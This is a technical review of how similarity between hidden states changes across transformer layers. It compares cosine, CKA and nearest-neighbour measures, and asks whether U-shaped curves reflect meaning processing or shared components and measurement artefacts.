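# U-shaped similarity across transformer layers, and whether late layers converge on the output vocabulary

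## What is being compared when similarity is plotted against depth?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates step by step. To study what the layers do, researchers often record these vectors at every depth, measure how similar they are to one another, and plot the result from the first layer to the last. This curve is called a similarity profile, and one common version is U-shaped. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, take the U as a sign that a model turns words into concepts, reasons with the concepts, and turns them back into words. Whether the curve supports that interpretation depends on which vectors are compared, and researchers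 have compared quite different ones.

### From token to prediction

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a decoder-only transformer, the design of GPT-3 and many later models, looks up the last token, "is", in its input embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream's value at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. A layer's relative depth is its number divided by the number of layers, so it runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

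Each layer makes two additions. Attention moves information between positions: it takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds at "capital", "France" and the other tokens so far, and adds the result to the stream at "is". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then computes something from the enlarged vector and adds that too. With h(ℓ) for the hidden state after layer ℓ:

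h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so whatever an early layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the network do cancel earlier output in this way.

After the last layer, the final normalisation rescales the state vector to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix then produces one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of the normalised state with that token's vector in the matrix. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

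The states at both ends of this path are tied to particular tokens. Before the first layer, the state at "is" is the same vector in every text that contains "is" (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position). After the last layer, training has pushed the state towards giving a high score to the actual next token, here "Paris". The training loss depends only on the final probabilities, so neither constraint applies directly to the middle states, which can take any form that later layers can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar division, in which the first state encodes little more than the current token, the layers in between do the computing, and the last state gives the prediction after a single matrix multiplication.

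The two ends need not be the same place, though, because the input end represents the token just read and the output end represents the token to come. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding. Some models, including GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters, use one matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models use two. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared each token's input vector with its output vector in OLMo-1B-0724, an untied model. The mean cosine was 0.012, so the two are practically perpendicular. The best rotation of one set onto the other raised the mean only to 0.440, and the best unrestricted linear map only to 0.574. In a model like this, a state that matched the output vector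 for "Paris" would normally still be far from the input vector for "Paris".

### Three measures

Cosine similarity takes two vectors and gives the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Multiplying the first vector by ten leaves the score at 0.96, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Rotating only one of the vectors can change the score, and so can adding the same vector to both. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0, but adding (5, 5) to each gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which score 0.98, even though the difference between the two vectors is unchanged. A part of the hidden state that is the same for all inputs in the comparison can therefore raise or lower a whole similarity profile without changing how the model distinguishes inputs.

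Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, works on tables. Run the same inputs through two layers or two models, write the states as the rows of two tables X and Y, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is the same as taking every pair of inputs, multiplying their dot product in X by their dot product in Y, and adding up. So CKA is high when pairs that are alike in one table are also alike in the other.

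Suppose four inputs have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at one layer, and another layer rotates all four by 90 degrees, doubles them and adds (100, 100). The CKA between the two layers is 1, because CKA does not depend on the mean, rotation or overall scale. If the second layer instead stretches only the first coordinate by a factor of three, CKA falls to 0.78. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to fall in such cases, because they show that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map would give every pair of representations the same score once the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

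Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual k-NN) starts from the same two tables and keeps even less. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in each table, then average over all inputs:

overlap = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with image models by measuring the overlap between each item's nearest neighbours, with k = 10. CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and they doubted that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, was worth scoring. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked for the ten nearest neighbours of one web text about ice climbing among 2,047 other texts. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven neighbours in common, which gives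 that text a score of 0.7. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model had none in common.

Mutual k-NN ignores rotation and scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that it also ignores the distances themselves and depends only on which points are the nearest neighbors. Whether it ignores the mean depends on how "nearest" is defined. Shifting all the points by the same amount doesn't change which are nearest by straight-line distance, but it can change which are nearest by cosine distance, which Wolfram and Schein use.

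None of these scales has an obvious baseline for unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculate in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations get a mutual k-NN score of k/(n − 1) by chance, where n is the number of inputs. This hardly matters in Wolfram and Schein's set-up, where it is about 0.005, but the score must rise to 1 as k approaches the number of inputs, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes. The chance level of CKA is a bigger concern because it grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Two unrelated sets of random vectors with as many dimensions as inputs score about 0.5.

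The meaning of a U-shaped curve also depends on whether the measure rises or falls with similarity. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses Information Imbalance, which takes the nearest neighbours in one table and measures how far down the other table's distance ranking they fall. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for no relation. The paper's translated sentences are most alike in the middle layers, so the curve is a U in Information Imbalance and an upside-down U in mutual k-NN.

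### Five comparisons under one name

Papers attach the phrase "layer similarity" to at least five different comparisons.

| What is compared | What stays fixed | Measures that apply | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs with different meanings | Model, layer | Cosine | States point in nearly one direction whatever the input |
| A text and its translation | Model, layer, meaning | Cosine, CKA, mutual k-NN | The language makes little difference, by that measure |
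| Two layers | Model, input | Cosine, CKA, mutual k-NN | The layers in between change little |
| Two models at matched relative depth | Inputs | CKA, mutual k-NN | Both models arrange the inputs in the same way |
| A hidden state and token vectors | Model | Cosine, dot product | The state points towards that token |

The U-shaped curve in Shao and colleagues' work shows between-input similarity, the comparison in the top row. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on logic and mathematics questions in five languages. At each layer, they took the cosine between the states for two different questions chosen at random from the same language, then averaged over 1,000 such pairs. CKA and mutual k-NN don't apply here because they compare two tables of vectors with matching rows, and a pair of unrelated questions gives only two vectors.

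When the same team compared each question with its own translation, using the same models and layers, the curve bent the other way. Similarity plateaued in the middle layers and fell at the end. The statement "similarity is low in the middle layers" therefore means little unless the writer specifies what is being compared.

Comparisons across languages also need to distinguish matching neighbours from shared coordinates. Doshi and colleagues show why with a theoretical network built from the best possible procedure for predicting synthetic languages that share an abstract grammar but differ on the surface. In that network the two languages occupy perpendicular coordinates, so the cosine between a sentence's state and its translation's is zero, yet the neighbour lists still match best in the middle layers. The paper calls matching neighbours "similarity" and shared coordinates "alignment".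 Only alignment lets a readout trained on one language work on the other without refitting. Raw cosine depends on alignment and on any shared component, but neighbour overlap can be high without either.

The natural way to compare two layers of one model is to take the cosine between their states for the same input. This could mislead if layers kept rotating the whole space. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, argue that this rarely happens in transformers because each layer only adds to the existing state. In a small image transformer, they found that after they subtracted the mean over all samples, the cosine followed the same course as CKA, which rotation does not affect. The evidence comes from an image model, but the reasoning about addition applies to language models too.

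The cosine between neighbouring layers can be high even when a layer changes the state substantially. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the current state and a third as long, the cosine is still about 0.95. Shao and colleagues find values above 0.95 towards the end of the middle layers and call those layers "idle". I would not call a layer that makes such an addition idle, and a later layer could make good use of it.

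 A high cosine between neighbours shows that the addition was short relative to the sum, which is a weaker claim.

Cosine similarity can't be used directly between two models, because their vectors often differ in number of dimensions and, even when the dimensions match, the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. Lopardo and colleagues compared the output vectors of the untied OLMo-1B run with the single matrix of a separate, tied run. The mean cosine between vectors for the same token was 0.014, rising to 0.669 after the best rotation. Wolfram and Schein avoid this problem by using mutual k-NN. Across 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, they find the highest overlap between layers at proportionally similar depths. This agreement between models doesn't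 show whether the states at any given layer bunch together or spread out.

One can compare a hidden state with the tokens' input vectors or their output vectors, and measure either closeness or rank. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state, then ranks tokens by their logits. A token can rank first even if the cosine between its output vector and the state is only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, as long as every other token has a lower logit.

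### The last token or the average

Most of these comparisons need one vector per text, but a text of fifty tokens has fifty hidden states at every layer. Shao and colleagues use the state at the last position, as do Wolfram and Schein. This makes sense in a decoder-only model, where information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The model also predicts the next token from that position's final-layer state.

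The drawback is that the left end of the curve depends on how the texts end. If every prompt ends in a question mark, all the states are identical before the first layer and the profile starts at exactly 1, whatever the questions are about. Shao and colleagues report that their starting values vary, and suspect that differences in tokenisation are the cause. Endings can also matter in later layers. Many of the neighbours that Llama and Gemma shared for the ice-climbing text had nothing to do with climbing, but ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

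Huh and colleagues, like Doshi and colleagues, average over all the tokens instead. At the input, this average mostly reflects how often each word appears, so two English texts full of "the" and "of" have similar averages, while a text and its translation may share almost nothing. The average also keeps the few extremely large values that transformers produce. Huh and colleagues cut off everything above the 95th percentile before making comparisons.

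The choice of which state to compare can determine whether an effect appears. When Huh and colleagues matched captions with images, the last-token state for the caption alone gave no strong signal. They then placed the caption in a prompt that ended just where the model would have to name what was in the image, and the last-token state did nearly as well as the average over tokens. The model evidently had the information, and the prompt determined whether it reached the last position in a usable form.

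Two questions remain. The first is why similarity between inputs is lowest at mid-depth. The middle layers may separate inputs because they encode meaning, a component shared across inputs may shrink and then grow again, or the prompts may force similarity up at both ends of the curve. The second is what "converging on the vocabulary" means. It could mean that late states can be read as words, that they lie close to word vectors, or that they return to where the early layers were. A state at 84 degrees from the output vector for "Paris" can be read as "Paris" without lying close to that vector. In OLMo-1B-0724, a state could sit exactly on the output vector for "Paris" and still be far from the input vector for "Paris".

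## Which comparisons give a U-shaped curve, and which do not?

The clearest U comes from comparing different questions in the same language. Shao and colleagues took questions from three logic puzzle datasets (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogicalDeduction) and one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and used GPT-4 to translate them from English into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. Both of their models, Llama (32 layers) and Qwen (28 layers), show a U whether the two questions are in English or in the same one of the other languages.

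The two questions in a pair come from the same dataset, so they share a task and a template. A ProofWriter question, for example, lists facts and rules about a few animals, then asks whether a statement such as "The tiger is not young" is true, false or unknown. Another ProofWriter question has different facts and rules but the same instructions, layout and three possible answers. The U-shaped curve therefore describes texts that differ in content but not in task or template. Two unrelated news articles might give a different curve.

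Shao and colleagues also rearranged the prompts. The original questions end with the list of answer options, which is the same every time in ProofWriter. The team moved the options to the front so that each prompt ends with its own question, and they say they did this to make the cosine similarity "more pronounced". This is reasonable when the measurement uses only the last token's state, but the curves come from prompts arranged to bring out the effect, and nobody knows how deep the U would be with the options left at the end.

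The paper lists no values for the U, but it does for one of the arches, which compares ProofWriter questions in English with their Chinese translations in Llama. This curve climbs quickly, stays high for many layers and then drops steeply. The cosine similarity rises from 0.582 after layer 1 to 0.772 after layer 4, peaks at 0.851 after layer 13 (a relative depth of 0.41), and is still 0.799 after layer 25. It then falls to 0.629 after layer 30 and 0.357 after layer 32, well below where it began. More than half of the fall from the peak happens in the last two layers.

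Some of that drop occurs in layers 21 to 30, which Shao and colleagues call idle on this dataset. The similarity between a question and its translation falls from 0.813 at layer 24 to 0.629 at layer 30.

### How one path can give both curves

The U and the arch look like two separate findings, but a single path through the layers can produce both. Suppose that each state is the sum of a language part and a meaning part:

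h = a·L + b·M

Here L is a vector for the language of the text and M is a vector for what it means. All of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Two different English questions share L but not M, so their dot product is a², and each has a squared length of a² + b². A question and its Chinese translation share M but not L. This gives

cos(different questions, one language) = a² / (a² + b²)

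cos(one question, two languages) = b² / (a² + b²)

Now let the language part be the larger one at both ends and the meaning part the larger one in between:

| Depth | a | b | Different questions, one language | One question, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Late | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In this example, the two cosines always add up to 1, so the arch is the U turned over. Shao and colleagues base their three-stage account on the two trends running in opposite directions. If real states behaved like those in the example, the second trend would add no evidence to the first. The similarity between different questions would then be 0.149 at Llama's peak of 0.851, and 0.643 at the last layer. Real states also contain things the example leaves out, such as wording found in only one text, which lowers both cosines, so the curves need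 not mirror each other exactly.

Only the ratio of a to b matters. The values (2, 1), (2, 4) and (8, 4) give exactly the same two curves, although neither part ever shrinks, so a U-shaped curve can appear even if the model never undoes anything. Along that path, similarity between different English questions falls in the middle because the model has added meaning, without removing anything that marks the text as English. It rises later because the model has added much more of the language part, while the meaning part stays at full size. The last state is four times as long as the first.

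The "language part", L, also covers more than language. It includes everything that two questions in the same language share with each other but not with their translations. In Shao and colleagues' prompts, this means the exact wording of the template and the closing punctuation, as well as the language itself (English or Chinese).

To separate these influences, we would also want pairs that differ in both respects, such as an English question and the Chinese version of a different question. In the example above, such pairs have a cosine of 0. If real pairs score 0.6, then something common to all the inputs accounts for that similarity, and the other two curves should be compared with a baseline of 0.6 instead of 0. Shao and colleagues do not plot this fourth kind of pair.

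Measures that compare whole tables of states give a third curve for the same path. If some meanings are closer to each other than others, and the English and Chinese texts have the same meaning vectors, their neighbour lists match perfectly at every depth, because adding the same language vector to every English state doesn't change which English texts are closest to which. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is then flat at 1, and so is CKA, because it subtracts the mean. A changing balance between language and meaning alone therefore can't produce an arch in either measure. For an arch to appear, the arrangement of the meanings has to agree better between the two languages in the middle layers than at the ends.

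### Texts and their translations

Raw cosine gives an arch in other models too, though the arch can be very flat. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) compared English questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with their Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese versions, averaging the states over all the tokens of a prompt instead of using the last one. In Bloom-7.1B, similarity rises rapidly in the early layers and stays between 0.97 and 0.99 through the middle. It then falls sharply between layers 24 and 30, to 0.36 for English and Arabic and 0.42 for English and Hindi. In Qwen-3-32B, similarity is about 0.99 for English with Spanish or French from layer 6 to layer 55, and just under 0.9 for English with Hindi. It declines only slightly after layer 55, so the Qwen curve is closer to a step than to an arch.

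Values of 0.99 are hard to interpret without a baseline. If we add another perpendicular vector of length 10, the same for all inputs, to every state in the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 2, the cosine between a prompt and its translation becomes 104/105, or 0.99. But the cosine between two prompts that share neither language nor meaning is 100/105, or 0.95. Tamo and colleagues compare only translations, so their plateau could reflect shared meaning, a large shared component or both, and the curve's rise and fall are more informative than its height.

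In their fine-tuning experiment, Qwen-3-32B was given English instructions with MMLU questions in other languages, and at first it answered in the language of the question only 8% of the time. Training just the last two layers raised this to more than 99% and raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. The final layers can therefore set the output language without reducing accuracy, which fits a similarity curve that drops there. Training can also change the output language elsewhere in the model. When randomly chosen layers were trained instead, 98% of answers were in the right language, but accuracy fell to 2%.

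Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on raw cosine. They recorded the last token's state at every layer for 1,000 questions in each of five languages (English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean). In Llama-3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 5) between the English questions and each of the four translations peaks in the middle layers. A shift in the balance between language and meaning wouldn't change this measure, so the peak suggests that the models arrange the questions more similarly across languages in those layers.

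Languages differ in how close their states are to those of English. When Tezuka and Inoue projected Llama's states onto the two directions of greatest variation, the languages started apart, drew together and separated again. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, while Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with it even in the middle layers. Tamo and colleagues' figures for Hindi fit this pattern.

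Tezuka and Inoue also looked for the parts of the network that cause the convergence. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron. They scored every neuron in layers 1 to 20 by how much its contribution moved a state towards the combined average position of English and the other language. They then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Normally, a sentence and its translation have more similar states than two unrelated sentences in the same two languages. With these neurons off, most of that difference disappeared, although some remained for Dutch and Italian. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

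This is the best causal evidence for the left side of the arch. The scoring used only average positions and ignored which sentence translates which, so the team didn't build the result into the selection. The control still leaves a gap, because a random neuron probably contributes little to the state. Switching off 1,000 neurons with large contributions of any kind might also destroy the matching.

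For the right side of the curve, Tezuka and Inoue scored neurons in layers 21 to 32 by how much they moved a state towards the average position of its own language. The highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the final layer, which agrees with the steep drop that Shao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. These neurons are also more language-specific than those found on the way into the shared region. Japanese and Dutch have 23% of the neurons on their two lists in common on the way out, compared with 39% on the way in.

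One of their measurements is close to the comparison that gives the U. Within each language, they counted how many dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the 1,000 last-token states. The number is fairly low in the first and last few layers and higher in the middle. A few dimensions are enough if all the states in a language point in nearly the same direction, so we would expect this pattern if similarity between different questions were high at both ends. The support is indirect, but it comes from ordinary questions without Shao and colleagues' reordered answer options.

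In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) describe a "U-shaped profile" in which Hebrew and English are most similar in the middle layers. By the usual convention, that shape is an arch. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks (experts) and a router that sends every token to a few of them. At each layer, they counted how often Hebrew and English text used each of the 128 experts, and measured similarity as the cosine between the two lists of counts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, similarity is low in the earliest layers, highest in the middle and lowest at the end. In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which mixes transformer layers with another design, they report only the low values at the end.

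These counts measure how many tokens go to each expert, not the content of the residual stream. Shuffling the translations would leave every similarity value the same, because the counts add up all the tokens in a language. The similarity also depends on how evenly each language spreads its tokens. If both languages spread them evenly over all 128 experts, the cosine would be 1 even if no word ever went to the same experts as its translation. Bar Joseph and colleagues find that Hebrew tokens concentrate in a few experts in the deepest layers while English tokens stay spread out, which alone would lower the similarity at the end of the curve.

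### Colour names

A decline from the first layer onwards is also possible. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), the inputs are short descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", written by speakers of different languages. The team asked whether a model that puts red close to orange in English also does so in Korean. To find out, they applied a form of CKA to matched colours in each pair of languages, using states averaged over tokens. The mean scores were:

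| Model | Input | Middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

In this cross-language comparison, the score is highest at the input in all six models. In most of them it then declines or levels off, but in Gemma-2-9B it falls far and then rises again, giving a U-shaped curve.

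That result does not necessarily contradict Tezuka and Inoue's arch, because the inputs are very different. A colour name has one to three words, and many names in a language reuse the same few words. "Dark green" and "light green" share a token before the first layer, and so do their Spanish equivalents. Averages of the input vectors can therefore group the colours in much the same way in both languages without any processing. The last token of a full question does not provide this similarity at the input. The measures also differ, since one uses only the five nearest neighbours and the other uses the whole pattern of similarities.

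The decline may also partly reflect CKA's chance level, which depends on how many directions the states use relative to the number of inputs. In the set of plain colour names, eight of the ten languages have fewer than 450 descriptions, while the states have thousands of dimensions. Loyola and colleagues find that their scores closely follow effective rank, a measure of how many directions the states use, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.99. They conclude that late layers lose detail as they compress, but a falling chance level would produce the same correlation. Shuffling the colours in one language and recomputing the score at every depth would show whether the chance level falls.

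A second comparison in the same work shows that the number of inputs can affect how far agreement falls across layers. Loyola and colleagues compared the models' arrangement of colour names with CIE-LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences that people see. For the two sets of colour names, agreement peaks between layers 0 and 6 and falls by about 80% by the last layer. When they cut the English names to 122, agreement still fell, but only by between a third and two thirds, depending on the model.

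### The same text in two models

Comparing models at matched depth keeps the text the same and changes the network. Wolfram and Schein found that layers in different models match best at similar relative depths, and this pattern is statistically significant for every pair of their models. It shows where the best match for a given layer lies, but doesn't by itself show whether the match gets better or worse from input to output, which is what a similarity profile would plot.

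Their worked example suggests that the match can persist late in the network. For the text about ice climbing, layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, both at a relative depth of about 0.95, share six of ten neighbours. Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 shared seven, which were different texts from the six. But this is only one text, compared at two pairs of layers, and the earlier pair is only roughly matched in relative depth (0.31 for Llama and 0.48 for Gemma).

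In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) measured how a difference between models changes with depth. To test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts, they trained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers, on English alone or on English plus one of eight other languages. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

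To compare two models, they found the rotation at each layer that best matched the models' vectors for 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts. For instance, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" nearer to red on the line from red to white than an English-only model does. The average gap between the two models' positions is their disagreement. They subtracted from this the disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random seed.

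The remaining disagreement is small at the input, largest in the middle layers and lower at the end, though still above its starting value, so agreement follows a U-shaped curve. Longer vectors would inflate this measure, but disagreement still peaked in the middle layers when the team scaled all the vectors to the same length. The pattern also held when both models had seen the same amount of English, and when they had trained on entirely separate English documents.

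This doesn't conflict with Wolfram and Schein's result. After the subtraction, the curve shows how much a second language adds to the ordinary differences between training runs, and those differences could vary across layers in any way. The models are also far smaller than Wolfram and Schein's, and the English-only ones had been trained on only about 50 to 100 million tokens. The curve also doesn't support the U that Shao and colleagues report, despite the similar shape, because two models can place "wedding dress" differently whether the concepts within each model are close together or far apart.

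### The curves side by side

In the following table, the shape refers to similarity, so a measure of disagreement appears the other way up.

| Source | Comparison | Measure | Models | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Different questions, one language | Cosine, last token | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | U |
| Shao and colleagues | One question, two languages | Cosine, last token | The same two | Arch |
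| Tamo and colleagues | English prompts and translations | Cosine, average over tokens | Bloom-7.1B, Qwen-3-32B | Early rise, plateau, late fall (slight in Qwen) |
| Tezuka and Inoue | English questions and translations | Neighbour overlap, last token | Llama-3-8B, Aya Expanse 8B | Arch |
| Bar Joseph and colleagues | Hebrew and English text | Cosine between counts of expert use | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | Arch in Qwen; lowest at the end in both |
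| Loyola and colleagues | Colour names in two languages | CKA, average over tokens | Six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters | Mostly a decline; a valley in Gemma-2-9B |
| Loyola and colleagues | Colour names and human colour space | CKA, average over tokens | The same six | Early peak, then a decline |
| Wolfram and Schein | Two models, same web texts | Neighbour overlap, last token | 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters | Best match at similar relative depth |
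| Mukherjee and colleagues | English-only and bilingual models, same concepts | Position along 50 contrasts, relative to seed variation | 40 models of 310 million parameters | U |

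## How much of the curve comes from the way similarity is measured?

Shao and colleagues take the low similarity in the middle layers as a sign that those layers work on what each question means. But the cosine between two questions can also be low because a component shared by all the questions has shrunk relative to everything else. A little algebra shows how closely the curve follows that shared component.

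### What the average cosine measures

Write each state at a given layer as the sum of a mean vector μ, which is the same for every input, and a deviation e, which differs from input to input:

h = μ + e

Suppose that the deviations average to zero and that those of different inputs are independent. Their average squared length is σ², the variance added up over all dimensions. The dot product of two inputs' states is then

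(μ + e₁) · (μ + e₂) = ‖μ‖² + μ · e₁ + μ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves ‖μ‖². By the same reasoning, the squared length of a single state averages ‖μ‖² + σ². If the states don't vary much in length, dividing one by the other gives a good approximation:

expected cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²)

Suppose the ratio ‖μ‖²/σ² is 4 in the early layers, 0.25 in the middle layers and 4 again near the output. The expected cosine similarities are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, which form a U-shaped curve.

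Here e, which statisticians would call noise, holds everything that distinguishes one question from another, including meaning. The cosine depends only on the ratio of ‖μ‖² to σ², as in the earlier example with language and meaning, so the formula fits both explanations of the minimum. In one, σ² stays at 1 while ‖μ‖² goes from 4 to 0.25 and back, so only the shared component changes and the questions are exactly as far apart in the middle as at the ends. In the other, ‖μ‖² stays at 4 while σ² goes from 1 to 16 and back, so the model does move the questions apart.

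The lengths of the states can separate these cases. Multiplying the average cosine by the average squared length gives an estimate of ‖μ‖², and the rest of the average squared length is σ². Suppose the cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over the last third of a model while the average squared length grows from 1 to 4. Then ‖μ‖² grows from 0.2 to 3.2 and σ² stays at 0.8. The distances between the questions wouldn't have changed, though a reader who saw only the cosine might conclude that they had shrunk.

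There is also an exact version, which needs no assumptions about noise. Scale every state to length 1 and average the results. With n inputs, the mean cosine over all pairs equals

(n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

where m is the average of the scaled states. For 1,000 inputs this differs from ‖m‖² by 0.001 at most. So when researchers average the cosine over random pairs of inputs, they are measuring how much of a typical state's direction is common to all the inputs. A U in the average is always a U in the shared component's *share* of the state. The open question is whether that share falls because the shared part shrinks or because the rest grows.

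### What centring does

Centring, which subtracts the mean over all inputs from every state at a layer, removes the component the states share, but it also removes the curve. The centred states sum to zero, so the dot products between different states must be negative on average. If the centred states have equal lengths, the mean cosine over all pairs is exactly −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 questions, that is about −0.001 at every layer of every model.

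The pair (6, 5) and (5, 6), which had a cosine of 0.98 earlier, is the most extreme case of this. Subtracting their mean, (5.5, 5.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The cosine of these centred vectors is −1, as the formula gives for two inputs.

Centring a between-input profile would flatten it even if the middle layers did spread questions apart by meaning, so a flat line doesn't show that the U was an artefact.

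Centring is more useful for comparing different kinds of pair. Suppose ‖μ‖² is 19, σ² is 1, and two questions on the same topic share a fifth of their variance. Their raw cosine is 0.96, compared with 0.95 for unrelated questions, and that gap is too small to see on most plots. After centring, the scores are 0.2 and 0. If the gap between related and unrelated pairs changes with depth, the change reflects the arrangement of the inputs, because both kinds of pair had the same mean subtracted.

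The result also depends on which texts are used to compute the mean. Subtracting the average state of ordinary web text from the states of logic puzzles leaves whatever the puzzles share with each other but not with the web text. The average cosine similarity can then still trace a U across layers, but that curve would reflect the puzzle format in particular.

### A few very large dimensions

The shared component may be concentrated in a few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for four early language models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles, it found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine in many layers.

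In GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between random tokens follows a U shape from layer 1 onwards. The last column below shows how much of that mean comes from the 765 dimensions outside the three largest contributors, calculated by multiplying the mean by those dimensions' share of it.

| GPT-2 layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top three dimensions | Contribution of the other 765 |
|---|---|---|---|
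| 0 (input) | 0.484 | 16% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 64% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 72% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 67% | 0.15 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 81% | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 97% | 0.02 |

The late rise comes entirely from three dimensions. Between layers 8 and 12, the total rises by 0.42 while the contribution of all the other dimensions falls. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the five largest contributors and recomputed the cosine, the mean stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of all four models.

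In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate the cosine in the final layer barely changed the predicted probabilities. At least in GPT-2, then, the late rise in similarity comes from dimensions that have little effect on the output, which makes it harder to explain the rise as preparation for output.

The other three models don't show a U-shaped curve. BERT's mean cosine rises from 0.07 at the input to 0.51 at layer 11, then drops to 0.37. RoBERTa's rises from 0.14 to 0.75 with small dips, and XLNet's rises from nearly zero to 0.98 and ends at 0.88. These are small, old models, and the pairs are tokens from anywhere in a text instead of the last tokens of prompts, so the results don't show what happens in Llama or Qwen. The same breakdown of Shao and colleagues' cosines would be easy to run because it uses the states they have already recorded.

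Centring removes a large dimension's mean but leaves its variance. If one coordinate varies between −100 and 100 across inputs and all the others between −1 and 1, the centred cosine between two inputs depends almost entirely on whether that coordinate has the same sign in both. Timkey and van Schijndel found this problem in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still determined which tokens looked alike after centring.

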